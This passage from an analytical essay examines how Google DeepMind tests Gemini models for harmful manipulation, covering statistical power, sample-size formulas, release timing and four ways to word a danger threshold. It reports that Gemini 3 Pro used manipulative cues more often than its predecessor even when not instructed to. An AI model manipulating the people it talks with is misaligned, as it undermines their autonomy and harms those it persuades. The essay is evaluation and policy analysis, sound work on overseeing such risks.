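Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was closer to the company's own definition, because it measured both beliefs and behaviour in people. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and that the results were not near the alert thresholds.

"Not significantly more" is weak evidence that there was no difference, especially in behaviour. Google reported results for 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 who read the flashcards. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, Google would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 22.5% donated after talking to one model and 15% after talking to the other.

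The comparison with the flashcards was also unlikely to detect small effects. Google DeepMind describes the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for its model tests. In their policy experiments, a chatbot told to manipulate people raised the share of donors by 2.6 percentage points. A study comparing groups of 421 and 189 people would detect a difference of that size only about one time in seven. This may not matter if the unpublished alert threshold is far above such small effects.

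Google also counted manipulative cues in the models' replies. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not Google had told it to manipulate, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Because Google bases this threshold on outcomes, it concluded that nothing important had changed, while a regulator concerned with process harm would have concluded that the new model was worse.

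Google combines beliefs and behaviour loosely in its verdicts on later models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a result only for beliefs. The largest odds ratio relative to the non-AI baseline was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model did not reach the alert threshold. If 20% of people changed sides after reading flashcards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise that to 47%. Many people would call this a "substantial" change in beliefs, so Google either sets a very high threshold for beliefs or also requires a change in behaviour, but the model card doesn't make clear which.

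The August verdict again included behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had some ability to influence both beliefs and behaviours in one-to-one conversations, but that its "overall efficacy" was below the alert threshold. Google acknowledged that its tests might not reveal everything the model could do, and that people misusing it could operate on a larger scale.

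For its next verdict, in *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of doing a new full one, because it had found no meaningful new capabilities. For Gemini 4 Argon in October, the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's list of the thresholds it could not rule out the model approaching without safeguards. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth, but not manipulation. thezvi also complains that the safety report often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. The 3.6 has the same problem, since a reader who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how far below it the model was.

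### How many people does a test need?

A developer might prefer one outcome simply because it is cheaper to measure. For an average rating, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)²

and for a yes-or-no act it is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who act in the two groups. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

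| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Attitudes: 12 points | About 70 |
| Attitudes: 2 points | About 2,450 |
| Attitudes: 1.5 points, the AI's lead months later | About 4,360 |
| Signing: 20% against 40% | About 80 |
| Signing: 20% against 25% | About 1,100 |

The number of people a test needs depends much more on the size of the effect than on the kind of outcome. Frontier models have changed attitudes by about 13 points and raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points, so fewer than 100 people per group would be enough to detect either effect. A test needs many more people when the threshold is low, or when most of the effect has faded before the researchers measure it.

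Some people also don't return for follow-up surveys. If 69% return, as in the debating experiments, a developer who wants 2,450 people in each group at the end has to start with about 3,560. Adjusting for each person's first rating reduces the number needed at the end, from 2,450 to about 1,250 if first and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7. Researchers usually can't make the same adjustment for a one-off act such as signing, because there is no earlier signature to compare it with.

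None of this is expensive for a company that trains frontier models. Participant pay was £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, so two groups of 3,560 would cost about £20,000, plus the follow-up. A rule that mentions experts costs more because they have to be paid too. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, 2,450 conversations of that length would cost about £80,000. Several developers could share one set of expert results if they used the same policies and recruited similar participants, and if public opinion on those policies hadn't changed much in the meantime.

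### Can a release wait for the result?

Time is a much bigger obstacle than money. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. A six-month follow-up of Gemini 3.6 Flash, begun on the date of its card, would have produced results in late January 2027, after the cards for three newer models. Even a one-month follow-up of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have ended after the date of Gemini 3.8 Flash's card.

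Academic research is even slower. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025, finished in May 2026 and contacted participants again that September. By then Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they tested, several times.

A developer might gain a few weeks by starting tests on an early version of a model, as Google already does for some other safety tests. The developer could also carry a durability result over from one model to the next, as Google did with its verdict for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it would have to assume that the new model's effects fade at the same rate.

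Suppose a new model changes attitudes by 20 points on the day. If it retained 14% of that effect, like the AI in the debating experiments, 2.8 points would be left after about ten months. But the retained share in those experiments could have been anywhere from 3% to 26%, so the remaining change could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.2 points. A regulator with a 3-point threshold for lasting change would not know whether to allow the release.

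### Four ways to word a threshold

A danger threshold can wrongly flag a system that would do no serious harm, or miss a dangerous one. The table applies four possible wordings of the threshold, with invented numbers, to the AI in the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

| Wording | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes as a screen, action as the trigger | If attitudes rise by 5 points, test donations; require safeguards if they rise by 5p per £1 | Safeguards required |
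| Action within a stated window | Require safeguards if donations rise by 5p per £1 within a day | Safeguards required |
| Durability monitored after release | Release the system, but add safeguards if attitudes are still 5 points higher after ten months | No safeguards |
| Separate thresholds by harm | Set an act and a time window for fraud, another for elections, and so on | Undecided for most harms |

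Screening models for attitude change saves effort, and following it with a test of action should prevent many false alarms about systems that inform people without getting them to act. The main problem is that the screen can miss dangerous models. Suppose a developer screens 100 models, of which 20 would exceed the threshold for action, and then tests only the 30 that change attitudes most. If the ability to change attitudes is unrelated to the ability to prompt action, the screen will miss about 14 of the 20. If the correlation between them is 0.5, close to the highest value consistent with the petition experiments, it will miss about 8.

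Google's procedure has the same two steps, with a closer assessment for any model that reaches an alert threshold. But Google says it measures behaviour as well as beliefs in the first step, which could prevent many of these misses if a high result on either were enough to raise the alert. Running both tests every time would cost little, because it takes few people to detect effects of the size researchers have found.

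A threshold for action within a stated window would catch a system that mobilises people without changing their minds. The EU's prohibition comes closest because it requires a decision, but it sets no window and covers only certain techniques. Such a threshold is prone to false alarms, since the acts that researchers can ethically request are mostly harmless. Claude's effect on donations was more than four times the 5p in the example, but it was only raising money for children.

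The length of the measurement window can also change the verdict. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 extra people in every hundred to sign a petition today, but 10 of them would have signed within a month anyway. The effect is 20 points after a day and 10 after a month. The smaller figure better measures the difference the chatbot made if the petition has no deadline, but the larger one does if it closes tonight. A short window can also miss dangers, because a romance fraudster may talk to a victim for weeks before asking for money.

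Checking after release whether attitude changes last doesn't delay a launch. It also ignores effects that soon disappear, so it should produce few false alarms about public opinion. iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* that OpenAI does part of this by monitoring for manipulation after release. But OpenAI looks for misuse, and it hasn't said that it will survey users months later to see whether their attitudes have changed.

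People may suffer the harm before the results are in. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after ten months, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. For fraud, the wording fails however quickly the developer responds, because it measures lasting change, which a fraudster doesn't need.

Separate thresholds would avoid that mismatch. Google's phrase "identified high stakes contexts" suggests this approach, and Akbulut and colleagues got different results for public policy, finance and health. But Google hasn't published a separate threshold for each context. A developer who did would miss other dangers, because a harm left off the list would have no threshold. Some of the listed harms would also be hard to test. For example, a threshold for fraud would have to rely on small or simulated losses.

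More tests also mean more false alarms. If a harmless system takes six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The developer could bring that chance back to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence in each test, but would need about 54% more participants. Detecting a rise in signing from 20% to 25% would take nearly 1,700 people in each group instead of 1,100.
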